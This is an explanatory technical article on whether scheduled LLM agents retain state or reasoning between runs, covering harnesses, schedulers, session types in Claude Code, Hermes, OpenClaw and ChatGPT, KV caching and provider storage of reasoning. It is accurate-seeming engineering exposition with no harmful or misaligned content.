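# Whether LLM agents retain state or reasoning between scheduled runs

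## What an LLM agent is and what happens in one run

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and generates more text. An LLM agent is an LLM combined with software that lets it take actions, such as reading files, sending messages, and running programs. Many agents work on a schedule. For example, a timer might start an agent every half hour or every morning at nine. The agent goes through a mailbox or a code repository, does any work it finds there, and stops until the timer starts it again. A run is one such period of work, from the event that starts it to the last output.

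The model computes nothing between calls, so a scheduled agent does not keep reasoning between runs. A later run can access an earlier run only through what that run stored or changed in the outside world, unless someone has retrained the model in the meantime.

### One call to the model

A model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that define the network. Using the model does not change its weights. In each use, known as a call, software sends the model text, called the context, and gets text back.

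*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps in a typical case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The software converts the text into tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in a fixed vocabulary. The model processes all of them and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the step. The call ends when the model generates a special token that marks the end of its turn, or when the output reaches a length limit. Many current models first generate reasoning tokens, text that works through the problem before the answer starts, by the same process.

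*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a call to the model as a function, f(p) → a, from a prompt p to an answer a. According to the paper, nothing carries over to the next call because the parameters don't change and the function has no global variables to store a history. Anything the next call needs from the last one has to be in the new prompt. A chatbot appears to remember the conversation because the software around it includes the earlier exchanges in each new prompt without showing them to the user.

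Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* documents an interface that is stateless by default, so the developer sends the whole conversation with every request. The developer can include replies in the model's name that the model never generated, and the model continues from them as it would from its own. Within a call, recalling an earlier reply is therefore no different from reading one that somebody else wrote.

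### The harness, the tool loop and the run

The software around the model is called the harness. It assembles the context, carries out the actions the model requests, and keeps the records. Van Duijn and colleagues write this as "agentic LLM = LLM + harness".

A model cannot open a file by itself, so it generates text that requests a tool call, such as a command to list a directory. In the loop that Bolin describes, the harness executes the command, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again with the longer text. The loop repeats until the model generates a message with no tool request. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. Codex sends the full history with every model call, even though the total amount of data sent then grows with the square of the conversation's length. Bolin says the main reasons are to keep every request stateless and to serve customers who do not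 want OpenAI to hold their data.

So even within a single run, the model relies on the transcript for what happened earlier. It can refer to a file edit it made a minute ago because the record of that edit is in its context. The gap between Monday's run and Tuesday's is the same kind of gap as the one between two calls ten seconds apart. They differ in how much of the earlier text the harness supplies.

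Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, applies this to scheduled work. It describes an always-on agent as asleep most of the time, meaning that the model generates no tokens between runs. Periodically, an event wakes the agent, which completes its task and saves information about what happened. Each run takes place inside a session, which is the transcript of messages and tool calls. Several runs can share one session or each can have its own, and this choice strongly affects what a later run receives.

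Cloudflare hosts agents for other companies, and its *Long-running agents* describes them as "durable identities, not always-on processes". Each agent exists continuously but runs intermittently. After about two minutes without work, the platform removes the agent from memory, and the agent then uses no computing power. Its name, small database, scheduled tasks and any deliberately saved checkpoints survive, but variables in memory, open network requests and half-finished callbacks are lost. When an alarm, web request or email arrives, the platform reloads the database and passes the event to the agent. Cloudflare calculates that if 10,000 agents are each active one percent of the time, about 100 are running at any moment.

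Engineers at Anthropic have built a system in which even the harness is disposable, because each session's log is stored outside it. If the harness crashes, a new one starts with the session's identifier, reads the log and resumes from the last event. The agent can continue its work after every running part of it has stopped, so it is fairly clear that the log provides the continuity.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

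Someone who asks whether an agent "keeps thinking" between runs may be asking whether information is stored, whether computation is running, or whether reasoning is retained. Reasoning is retained if the text in which the model worked out a decision, and not just the decision, will be in the context of a later call.

An agent's information can persist between runs even when its computation and reasoning do not. Cloudflare's running example is a project manager agent that runs at nine each morning to check deadlines. Suppose that on Monday it finds a task overdue, reasons that the person responsible is nearly done and needs no reminder, and saves only the task's status, "in progress". On Monday night, the status is still in the database, but no computation is running and the reasoning is gone. Tuesday's run can read the status, but it has no record of why nobody got a reminder. If a user asks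 on Tuesday, the model will generate a plausible explanation without access to Monday's reasoning.

By default, an agent loses its working state when a session ends. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) lists the losses as observations, tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, adds active hypotheses and partial plans, which disappear with the context unless something outside the model holds a copy. In *Quine* (2026), which treats each agent as an ordinary operating-system process, the contents of the context window belong to process memory and disappear when the process exits, while the file system remains. In the coding agents that *Memorix* (2026) covers, the lasting memory consists of ordinary files in the project directory or in shared locations.

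A harness can also deliberately save a model's reasoning. Codex sends reasoning from earlier calls back to OpenAI's servers in encrypted form, and Anthropic's interface returns "thinking blocks" that the developer can send back with the next request. In both cases, the reasoning is stored text supplied again as input. Under Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* rules, a block from the model Claude Fable 5.1 stays valid only while everything before it in the conversation is unchanged and the current model can read it. Otherwise the interface rejects the request or drops the block. By default, Anthropic enforces this check only for newer accounts. When a harness replaces a long conversation with a summary and starts again from there, the facts in the summary carry over, but "the model thinks afresh". According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, some models keep earlier thinking as input for later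 turns and others strip it out. So two agents with the same design, files and session can differ in whether yesterday's reasoning reaches today's run.

Computation can also happen without reasoning. For example, an agent can start a long software build on another machine and go dormant until the build finishes. While the machine runs the build, no model is generating anything.

### A formal model

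A little notation makes the claim precise. Number the runs t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let θ stand for the model's weights, S(t) for the stored state when run t begins, and W(t) for the state of the outside world at that moment. Stored state here means everything outside the model that a run may read: transcripts, memory files, databases, schedules. Run t produces a record R(t), which contains all of its text, including the reasoning, along with its tool calls and their results. Some of that record goes into storage and turns S(t) into S(t+1). The agent's actions, together with everything else that happens in the meantime, turn W(t) into W(t+1). Then

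$$P\big(R(t+1)\mid S(t+1),\,W(t+1),\,\theta,\,R(t)\big)=P\big(R(t+1)\mid S(t+1),\,W(t+1),\,\theta\big).$$

The equation means that once you know what is in storage, the state of the world and which weights are in use, learning what the last run thought does not change the probabilities of anything the next run will do. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Monday's run may still determine everything about Tuesday's, but only through S or W. If the harness saves the full transcript with its reasoning, R(t) is part of S(t+1) and the equation is trivially true. If it saves one line, only that line of the transcript is available to the next run. *MemoryArena* (2026), a benchmark for tasks that extend over several sessions, has much the same structure. The agent's actions depend on a memory that starts out empty, and the traces of earlier sessions are no longer directly accessible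 once those sessions end.

The equation assumes three things. First, each run draws its tokens with fresh randomness. If a harness reused the same random seed, two runs could agree even though nothing passed between them.

Second, the provider's servers must hold no hidden state that alters the output. OpenAI does save responses for 30 days by default, according to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, and a new request can continue from an old response by including its identifier. Anthropic has a similar option in beta, in which a conversation thread expires five minutes after its last request. But text retrieved by identifier enters the context like any other text, so it belongs in S(t+1) even though the provider stores it. Providers also cache intermediate results to avoid recomputing them, which violates the premise only if it changes what the model generates.

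The third premise is that nobody retrains the model on R(t) between runs. If the provider did, part of the record would reach the next run through θ.

S also has to include any variables left in memory, as well as files. On Cloudflare's platform, if a second event arrives within the two minutes before hibernation, the old variables may still be in memory, and they are then part of the stored state for that run. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) shows how many other ways state can pass between runs. It compares repeated runs of the same task, which is sound only if the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference. Each run therefore has a new workspace and a new session, shares no history directories, caches or memory with any other run, and writes nothing back for later runs to read. Credentials for the language model's interface may stay the same. None of the rules concerns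 the language model itself, which has no state to reset.

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tests the claim by giving agents one way to pass information between sessions. The experiment used a code repository with two interchangeable login modules, only one of which a team had approved. One session recorded the team's decision, which appeared nowhere in the code, and a fresh session then had to choose a module. The second session chose wrongly every time when it had no access to the stored memory, and never when it did. The result was the same for a frontier model and for Haiku, Anthropic's small model, with five repeats (K = 5). The sample is tiny and the task artificial, but without the note the stronger model did no better than the weaker one, as the equation predicts.

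### Undoing a run, and mistaking coincidence for memory

If the weights are unchanged and someone restores the stored state and the outside world to how they were before run t, every possible outcome of the next run is exactly as likely as if run t had never happened. Researchers already restore stored state in experiments. In the main test of *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), an agent goes through 32 separate conversations that share one persistent state, so a change in one can affect the next. In a follow-up test, the initial state is restored before every answer, so changes to it can't affect later answers.

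Outside a laboratory, restoring the agent's surroundings to an earlier state is harder than restoring the agent itself. Copying back a folder of files takes seconds, but a sent email stays in the recipient's inbox, and a reply can lead the next run back to the matter someone tried to erase. A restored agent may not repeat its earlier actions either, because its tokens are sampled again, though with the same probabilities.

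The other consequence is that two runs of one model on much the same input will often arrive at the same thought with no communication between them. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started fresh agents five times on unchanged files, and describe each round as "an effectively identical input". The rate at which the agents acted on the files' contents did not decline steadily from round to round. The login-module experiment may show the same effect. The agents without memory called the choice a tie and guessed, yet all the guesses were wrong. For a single model, the chance of that happening with coin flips is 1 in 32, so the guesses probably leaned towards one module.

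*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when one model answers the same open-ended prompt many times, the average similarity of its answers exceeds 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale computed from numerical representations of the text. That figure may overstate how similar the ideas are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas also pass the 0.8 threshold. Instead of using the similarity scale, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 models to "Write a metaphor about time" and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. This number is towards the high end, because time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. However, the answers came from different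 models made by three companies, whereas successive runs of a scheduled agent normally have identical weights and nearly identical instructions.

An agent may write on Tuesday that it "still" considers a deadline unrealistic even when its context contains nothing from Monday's assessment, so the word "still" is not evidence of memory. A better test is to run the agent several times on the project as it stands on Tuesday, starting from a copy of the agent's state taken before Monday's run. If the agent reaches the same judgement about as often as it does from its current state, Monday's run had little effect on that judgement.

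## How a timer wakes an agent and what it is given

A model generates text only when software calls it, so it cannot start its own next run. Runs are started by a scheduler, an ordinary program, usually part of the harness, that keeps a list of jobs and checks their due times against the computer's clock. OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat apps. Its scheduler is part of the Gateway, a program that runs continuously. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, scheduled jobs run "inside the Gateway process, not inside the model", so no job starts if the Gateway isn't running.

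### From the clock to the model

Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* describes the whole sequence for Hermes, a similar agent. Suppose a user has asked Hermes to check every two hours that a web server is up, and the next check is due at nine. Once a minute, the scheduler reads its file of jobs and compares each job's next run time with the current time. At nine, it opens a new session for the server check. The harness then assembles the context from the agent's standing instructions, descriptions of its tools, the current time, the job's own prompt and any skills (reusable written instructions) that the user attached to the job.

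The harness calls the model only at this point, and the tool loop runs until the model gives a final answer about the server. The harness saves the answer to a file, sends it to the user's chat, records the run and writes the next run time, about eleven o'clock, into the job's entry. Until then, the only work on this job is checking the current time against the next run time once a minute.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in much the same way. For jobs inside an open session, the scheduler checks for due jobs every second. If a job comes due while the model is responding, the scheduler queues the prompt and submits it when the response ends. The model plays no part in this and receives no signal that a prompt is waiting.

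The scheduled prompt is added to the model's context as text. Hermes has a feature called a heartbeat, a recurring wake-up inside an existing conversation, and Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes the injected prompt as "an ordinary user message". The prompt carries a label with the interval, and only that label shows that a timer sent the message rather than the user.

The scheduler may also determine which model runs. In Hermes, a job with no model of its own uses whatever default is set when it starts. If the user has set no separate default for scheduled jobs, that is the main model, so a user who changes the main model on Monday evening also changes which model does Tuesday morning's check. In the notation of the formal model, θ can then differ between two runs without any retraining.

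A timer can go off without waking a model. Nous Research lets users attach a script that runs first and can cancel the agent's run. The script might compare the number of open issues in a project with the number it saved last time, and print an instruction not to wake the agent if the two match. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* describes a similar feature, with a minimum of 30 seconds between checks. The script receives the state it saved last time, compares it with what it finds now, and starts the agent only if the difference matters. An agent may therefore appear to watch a code repository around the clock when a short script does the checking and the model runs only after a change.

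### What the woken model sees

The scheduler also determines which session the prompt goes into. A fresh-context run starts without the transcript of earlier runs, while a shared-context run adds the prompt to an existing conversation. Some products start a new session but give it an extract from earlier work.

In a fresh-context run, the prompt must be self-contained. Nous Research gives "Check on that server issue" as an example of a bad prompt, because a new session has no record of any issue. The recommended version gives the server's address, the user name, the command to run and the web page that should respond. Hermes also leaves out a project's instruction files unless the job specifies the project's folder.

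Two runs that start with a fresh context can still find very different amounts of earlier work. Claude Code's desktop app opens a new session for each scheduled task, but by default the task runs in the user's own folder with any uncommitted changes, so a half-finished edit from Monday is still there on Tuesday. Cloud tasks run on Anthropic's servers, which clone the repository again for every run, normally from its main branch. The agent normally puts its changes on a separate branch. Until somebody merges Monday's branch, Tuesday's run starts from code without Monday's work, and it could fix the same bug again unless it is instructed to check open branches first.

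A prompt can be much vaguer when the run shares the conversation's context. Claude Code's in-session loop has a built-in prompt for users who supply none, and its first instruction is to continue any unfinished work from the conversation. Anthropic also restricts irreversible actions, such as deleting files, to those that continue something the transcript already authorised. Both rules would make little sense in a fresh session, which has no unfinished work or earlier authorisations. Nous Research similarly recommends Hermes heartbeats when the recurring prompt needs the conversation's context, and a separate scheduled job when it doesn't.

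Including the full conversation history makes the input longer on every call. OpenClaw's developer estimated that a heartbeat uses about 100,000 tokens with the full history and roughly 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session, though the first figure depends on the length of the conversation. A model that can see every old request may also resume one that the user has dropped.

An extract avoids much of this. Hermes has a setting called continuity, which puts the job's most recent output at the top of the next prompt. Nous Research offers it because jobs otherwise start "with amnesia", and a job that looks for news will report the same stories each time. With continuity on, the model can read yesterday's report and leave those stories out. The prompt still leaves out stories that yesterday's run considered and rejected, unless the report mentioned them. The harness skips runs that found nothing,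 so after a quiet week the model gets the last report that had findings.

OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* describes a type of job that runs in a separate session and reads a limited portion from the end of the conversation in which the user created it. The job adds its final answer to that conversation, but its tool calls and intermediate work stay in the separate session. OpenClaw also lets jobs run in a fresh session each time, in the agent's main session, or in their own named session that grows from run to run. It suggests a named session for work such as a daily team update that builds on earlier summaries.

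ChatGPT is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* says that monitoring tasks, which check for a change and notify the user when they find one, "can use information from previous runs". This could mean that the model receives the earlier transcript, the earlier answers or a summary. The tasks are closely tied to conversations, since deleting a task's chat pauses the task. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* advises users to do the work once in a chat, correct the result and then schedule it from the same chat.

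| Product and type of job | Session | What the model receives from earlier runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, in-session loop | The open session | The conversation so far |
| Claude Code, desktop task | New for each run | No transcript, but the local folder as earlier runs left it |
| Claude Code, cloud task | New for each run, or an existing thread in a project | No transcript and a new copy of the repository, or the thread's history |
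| ChatGPT, monitoring task | Tied to a chat | Some information from previous runs, in a form OpenAI does not specify |
| Hermes, heartbeat | The open session | The conversation so far |
| Hermes, scheduled job | New for each run | Nothing by default, or the last output with continuity on |
| OpenClaw, main session | The agent's main session | The conversation so far |
| OpenClaw, current session | Separate, linked to a chat | The last part of that chat |
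| OpenClaw, isolated | New for each run | The job's own notes, if it has any |
| OpenClaw, named session | The job's own, kept between runs | The history of that session |

When a run is given the conversation so far, the harness may replace the older parts of a long transcript with a summary. Any of these runs may also read files that earlier runs wrote, if it has access to them.

The chat session doesn't have access to the scheduled job's session either. Hermes shows the job's report in the chat, so the user sees what looks like one conversation with one agent, but by default the report isn't added to the chat's history. If the user then asks about "Task #2", the agent in the chat may have to ask what Task #2 is, unless the chat app quotes the report in the reply. A Hermes setting prevents this by copying each report into the chat's history.

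### How OpenClaw changed its heartbeat

OpenClaw tried several of these arrangements within a year. Its *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), dated 7 January, describes the Gateway prompting the agent in its main session every 30 minutes. The default prompt told the agent to read HEARTBEAT.md if the file existed, consider outstanding tasks, and check on its user from time to time during the day. HEARTBEAT.md was a short checklist in the agent's workspace that the user could edit or ask the agent to edit.

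In a later, stricter version of the prompt, OpenClaw told the agent to follow the file closely and added, "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats." The likely reason is that the agent, which could see the entire conversation and had been told to consider outstanding tasks, kept finding them there. Users could also run the heartbeat in a fresh session, but the main session remained the default.

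Later in 2026, OpenClaw retired the heartbeat as a separate mechanism. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, an upgrade tool turns each heartbeat into an ordinary automation job with its own schedule, prompt, model and session. The tool imports supported content from HEARTBEAT.md and moves the file to a backup folder. After that, the harness no longer reads a file of that name. Each job can instead have a scratch, a short private note stored in OpenClaw's database and added to the job's context at every run. The agent can rewrite the scratch of the job it is running, but this does not give it access to other jobs' notes.

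Before the migration, heartbeats suppressed duplicate messages. The new jobs don't, so OpenClaw warns users that they may receive the same update more than once. Under the old design, a user might have concluded that the agent remembered reporting a problem, but at least some of that apparent memory was a filter in the delivery software.

The instructions and notes for OpenClaw's default scheduled job have moved since January, but the model still starts each run with the shared history in its context. Setup creates this one job, called "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes unless the model provider specifies another interval. It waits until the agent is idle and then runs in the main conversation.

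### When the agent chooses its next wake-up

Some agents set their own timers. If a user starts a loop in Claude Code without giving an interval, the model chooses a delay after each run, between one minute and one hour. It tends to choose a short delay while a software build is finishing and a longer one when nothing is pending. Claude Code prints the delay and the reason for it.

The harness carries out the choice by storing the wake-up as a one-time task in the same list as other scheduled tasks. The user can see it there and cancel it.

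If a run ends without choosing another delay or stopping the loop, Claude Code sets a fallback wake-up about 20 minutes later. If the fallback run also does neither, the loop ends. In a background session, the loop also stops if the session's process has crashed and is not running when the wake-up is due. Restarting the process doesn't restart the loop, so the user has to ask the agent to resume it. The transcript may still contain a line such as "checking again in ten minutes", but that line won't wake the agent without a stored timer.

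OpenClaw lets a job propose its next check in a similar way. The model might request one in four hours, and OpenClaw counts the delay from the end of the run. The user can set a shortest and longest delay, and the harness silently adjusts any proposal outside that range. If the longest delay is one hour, an agent that proposed four hours will wake after one, even if its transcript records four. The harness ignores the proposal if the run fails. An accepted delay survives a Gateway restart because the deadline is stored.

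In Claude Code's loop, the next run continues in the same session and can read the printed reason for the delay. If an isolated OpenClaw job sets its own delay, the next run starts in a new session and can't read the reason unless the earlier run left a note.

Writing "I'll keep an eye on it" at the end of a run does not schedule another one. OpenClaw guards against a version of this problem in isolated jobs. If the agent replies only with an interim message such as "on it", and no other agent is still working on the result, the harness prompts the model once more for the result. Otherwise the run would end and the promised work would never happen. Users can check the list of scheduled jobs to see whether an agent will return to something.

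### How a run learns what time it is

A model has no built-in clock, so a run has the current time only if the harness puts it in the context or the model requests it through a tool, such as the date command. Hermes adds a line to each scheduled job's prompt with the time at which the run started, in the job's own time zone. A job set for 9 a.m. in New York gets New York time even if its owner lives in London. Forty minutes into a run, the line still gives the start time, and the model has to check again to get the current time.

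A desktop task due at 9 a.m. may run at 11 p.m. if the computer was asleep all day. Anthropic suggests adding a condition to the prompt, such as an instruction to skip the review after 5 p.m. and post a summary of what the agent missed. This condition works only if the agent finds out the current time. A model that infers the time from the schedule in its prompt will assume it is morning.

To work out how long it has been dormant, an agent also needs the time of its previous run, which a fresh-context run may not have. One use Anthropic suggests for cloud tasks is a job that runs every weeknight and labels the issues opened "since the last run". Each run is a new session, so the model has to find out when the last one was, perhaps from the date of the summary it posted to the team's chat. If it assumes that 24 hours have passed, it will be right from Tuesday to Friday. On Monday, the last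 run was 72 hours ago, so the agent will miss most of the issues from the weekend.

The model can use a shared transcript to work out exactly how much time passed between messages only if they have timestamps. Without timestamps, a ten-second gap looks the same to it as a ten-hour gap. The content may offer clues, such as a build that was running in one message and has finished in the next, but these give only a rough idea of how long the gap was.

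Software can measure the interval instead, which is usually safer. In OpenClaw's earlier design, HEARTBEAT.md could list tasks with different intervals, such as checking email every 30 minutes and the calendar every two hours. OpenClaw stored when each task last ran and included only the due tasks in the prompt. If none were due, it did not call the model. The model could therefore check the calendar on time without estimating how long ago it had last done so.

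### How much of the day a scheduled agent is active

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose an agent checks a mailbox every 30 minutes, day and night, and each run takes 40 seconds. That makes

$$\frac{24 \times 60}{30} = 48 \text{ runs a day}, \qquad 48 \times 40 \text{ s} = 1920 \text{ s} = 32 \text{ minutes}.$$

Assuming each run takes 40 seconds, the agent is active for 32 of the day's 1,440 minutes, or about 2.2%. It is dormant for the other 23 hours and 28 minutes, in stretches of 29 minutes and 20 seconds. The active share rises in proportion to the length of a run, so two-minute runs would bring it to 6.7%. The model generates text for less time than the agent is active, because during part of each run it is waiting for tools, such as the mail server.

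The interval between runs matters just as much. In Claude Code's self-paced loop, the shortest delay an agent can choose is one minute. If its runs took 40 seconds and it always chose that delay, it would start a run every 100 seconds, or 864 times a day, and be active 40% of the time. If it always chose an hour, it would run about 24 times a day and be active 1.1% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic limit ChatGPT's recurring tasks and Claude Code's cloud tasks to one run an hour, so neither can run every 30 minutes.

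Having a script check for new mail first would reduce the model's running time further. If new mail had arrived before only 5 of the 48 checks, the script would wake the model five times, and the model would run for a total of 200 seconds, or 0.2% of the day.

The choice of session hardly affects these percentages, but it greatly affects how much text the model processes. OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat with full history uses 100,000 tokens, so 48 runs a day use 4.8 million. In fresh sessions of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens each, the same runs use 96,000 to 240,000. Most of the difference is old conversation that the harness resends at every wake-up.

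## What the provider's servers keep between calls

Most agents use a model on a provider's servers, and the provider may save intermediate results from one call so that the model doesn't have to process all of an old conversation again when the harness resends it. This saved data is called the KV cache, after the keys and values it contains. It is the first place to look for something left inside the model system after a run, because it consists of the network's own internal numbers. The cache can make a later run faster and cheaper, but the provider could recompute everything in it from the text.

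### Keys and values

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers, often several dozen. At each layer, every token has a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Tokens influence each other through attention, which several units called heads compute in parallel. Each head multiplies each token's vector by matrices from the weights to get three vectors: a query, a key and a value.

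Suppose the context ends with "The invoice from Lopez is overdue, so email" and the model is working out what comes next. At the last token, each head compares that token's query with the key of every token so far. If the key for "Lopez" matches well, the head takes a large share of the value for "Lopez". For token t, the head's output is

$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}a_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad a_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})},$$

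where q, k and v are the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. The outputs feed into the next layer, and the last layer leads to the probabilities for the next token.

The model uses a token's query only while processing that token, but it needs the key and value again for every later token. Because the sums run only over tokens up to t, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. Adding text at the end doesn't change them, so the server can save them. Without saved keys and values, it would have to process the entire context again for each token it generated.

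### How a server matches a repeated prefix

Keeping the keys and values after the call ends is called prompt caching. When a new request arrives, the server looks for the longest saved stretch of text that exactly matches the start of the request. It loads the keys and values for that stretch, and the model processes only the rest. The match has to start at the first token because changing a token can change the keys and values of every token after it.

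OpenAI caches only prefixes above a minimum length, which is 1,024 tokens for its recent models, and looks for matches only at certain points, such as the ends of messages. The saved numbers are stored on individual machines, so a machine without a matching entry has to process the whole prompt, even if another machine has one.

If a scheduled agent's harness writes the current time at the top of the prompt, the prefix is different at every wake-up and the model has to process everything below it again. OpenAI recommends putting timestamps at the end. Changing the model also makes the cached entries useless, since different weights produce different keys and values from the same text. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* warns that a model switch causes a slow, uncached turn.

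### How long the cache lasts

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives cached prompts a default lifetime of five minutes, with a one-hour option at a higher price. DeepSeek's *Context Caching* describes a hard-disk cache that is on by default for all users. When it introduced this cache, DeepSeek (2024) said that unused entries typically last from a few hours to days. Google also caches by default on Gemini 2.5 and newer models, whether its servers store the conversation or the developer resends it.

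| Provider and setting | How long an entry lasts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later, default | At least 30 minutes after the last use |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later, long option | At least 12 hours after the server writes it |
| OpenAI, earlier models, in memory | Usually 5 to 10 minutes without use, at most an hour |
| OpenAI, earlier models, extended | Usually about 30 minutes, at most 24 hours |
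| Anthropic, default | 5 minutes after the start of the last request that used it |
| Anthropic, long option | 1 hour, counted in the same way |
| DeepSeek, disk cache | A few hours to days without use (2024 figure) |

Anthropic counts the cache's five-minute lifetime from the start of a request, so a response that takes four minutes to generate leaves only about one minute for a follow-up. Claude Code's scheduler starts most recurring jobs a little late so that users' jobs don't all call the servers at the same moment, but it starts each run of a five-minute job 15 seconds early. According to Anthropic, the cache would already have expired if a run started exactly five minutes after the last one. The early start makes the agent's text cheaper to process but doesn't change what the agent receives.

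The saving can be large for a heartbeat that carries 100,000 tokens of history, as in the OpenClaw estimate. Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5.5 are $4 per million input tokens without caching, $8 to write a million tokens to the one-hour cache and $0.20 to read them back. For 48 wake-ups a day, counting only the old history in the first call of each run, the cost is

$$48\times0.1\times\$4=\$19.20 \text{ without caching},$$

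$$0.1\times\$8+47\times0.1\times\$0.20=\$1.74 \text{ with the one-hour cache}.$$

The second figure holds only if every wake-up finds the entry and renews it. The five-minute cache would not help here, because it would expire about 25 minutes before the next wake-up.

### How large the cache is

For a transformer that keeps keys and values for every token at every layer, the size in bytes is

$$2\times\text{layers}\times\text{key-value heads}\times\text{head dimension}\times\text{bytes per number}\times\text{tokens}.$$

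The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, that makes

$$2\times80\times8\times128\times2=327{,}680\text{ bytes},$$

or about 328 kB for each token. A context of 100,000 tokens takes about 33 GB.

The same 100,000 tokens of English would take roughly 400 kB as plain text, so the cache is about 80,000 times larger. The model's 70 billion weights take about 140 GB at the same precision, as much memory as the caches for a little over four such conversations. The cache's size is a good reason to delete entries after minutes or hours, even though the text would cost almost nothing to keep for years.

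Newer designs often need less cache space. Llama 3.1 70B already has 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, which makes its cache an eighth of the size it would be if each head had its own set. DeepSeek compressed the cache further with multi-head latent attention, which it credits with making storage on cheap disks practical.

### Why the cache is not ongoing thought

The text and the weights determine the contents of the cache, apart from rounding, so in the formal model the cache adds no information beyond S and θ. No program works on the cache while the agent is dormant, so a key that the server saved on Monday evening is the same list of numbers on Tuesday morning, if it still exists. When the next call arrives, the model reads the saved keys and values and adds new ones for the new text.

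If the cache entry has expired, the server recomputes the same keys and values from the old text, which takes longer and costs more. A conversation can therefore continue after a week's pause, long after the provider has deleted its cache. OpenAI also lets developers fill the cache before the first real request. The server processes the prompt and saves the keys and values without generating any output.

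Exact prefix matching prevents a cache from carrying the effects of removed reasoning into a later run. Suppose Monday's run generates 2,000 reasoning tokens and then a one-line answer, and the harness later removes the reasoning. The model computed the answer's keys and values with the reasoning in its context, so they depend on it. If the server reused them on Tuesday, the reasoning would affect the new run despite no longer being in the context. But removing the reasoning changes the prefix, so the model has to process the answer again without it. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes this result for models that drop old reasoning, which process the conversation as if the reasoning had never been there.

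The cache reveals whether somebody has recently sent the same text. OpenAI warns application developers about "cache-hit probing", in which a user submits guesses and checks which ones the server has cached. A run that can see its own usage figures could in principle learn this way that an earlier request started with the same prompt, but it would learn nothing else about that request.

Recomputing the cache can also produce slightly different numbers. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server may group its additions differently when it processes a long prompt all at once than when it first generated the text token by token. This barely changes the next token's probabilities, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change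 which one the model generates, and the rest of the text may then diverge. Whether the cache is still available can therefore occasionally affect what a run does, but the difference comes from rounding and carries no information about the earlier run's reasoning.

### Conversations stored by the provider

A stored conversation may contain text that exists nowhere else, so losing it can be much worse than losing a cache entry. If a harness relies on OpenAI's stored responses but omits the previous response's ID, the model receives none of the earlier text, even though the server still has it.

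Jobs that run infrequently can lose the text itself. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default, so a job that runs on the first of every month and relies on the last response's identifier would fail on 1 February to find the response from 1 January, 31 days earlier. A harness that keeps its own transcript avoids this problem.

### What happens to the reasoning

Until recently, providers often dropped reasoning tokens from the input to later calls. When GPT-5.5 was the recommended model, OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* described conversations that carried over the input and output from each step but discarded the reasoning. In the version for its newer models, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 models include available reasoning from earlier turns by default. Developers can limit this to reasoning from the current turn.

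Anthropic has made a similar change. Its Fable and Mythos models, Opus models from 4.5 on, Sonnet models from 4.6 on, and Haiku 5.5 keep the reasoning from all earlier turns. Older models, including Haiku 4.5, keep only the current turn's reasoning. A turn starts with a user message and continues through any number of tool calls until the final answer. All these models therefore keep their reasoning across tool calls within a turn, provided the harness sends that reasoning back.

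A scheduled agent usually starts a new turn each time it wakes up. Hermes, for example, delivers its heartbeat as an ordinary user message. If the agent uses Haiku 4.5, each heartbeat therefore removes all the reasoning from previous runs, and the model sees only the earlier messages, tool calls and results. If its owner starts a new session with Haiku 5.5, keeping the same schedule and prompt, Tuesday's run can also receive Monday's reasoning.

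Anthropic's API makes the model's reasoning hard to inspect. It returns each thinking block with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The harness sends this copy back, and Anthropic's server decrypts it for the model. The developer sees either a summary or, by default on most current models, an empty field. A different model writes the summaries, and the model that did the reasoning never receives them. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and offers summaries on request. When it does not store the responses, it returns the reasoning encrypted.

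Encryption also prevents a harness from fabricating Claude's reasoning. A developer can write a reply in Claude's name but not a thinking block, because the server checks that Claude generated the block. If someone puts text in the block's empty field, the server ignores it and uses the encrypted copy.

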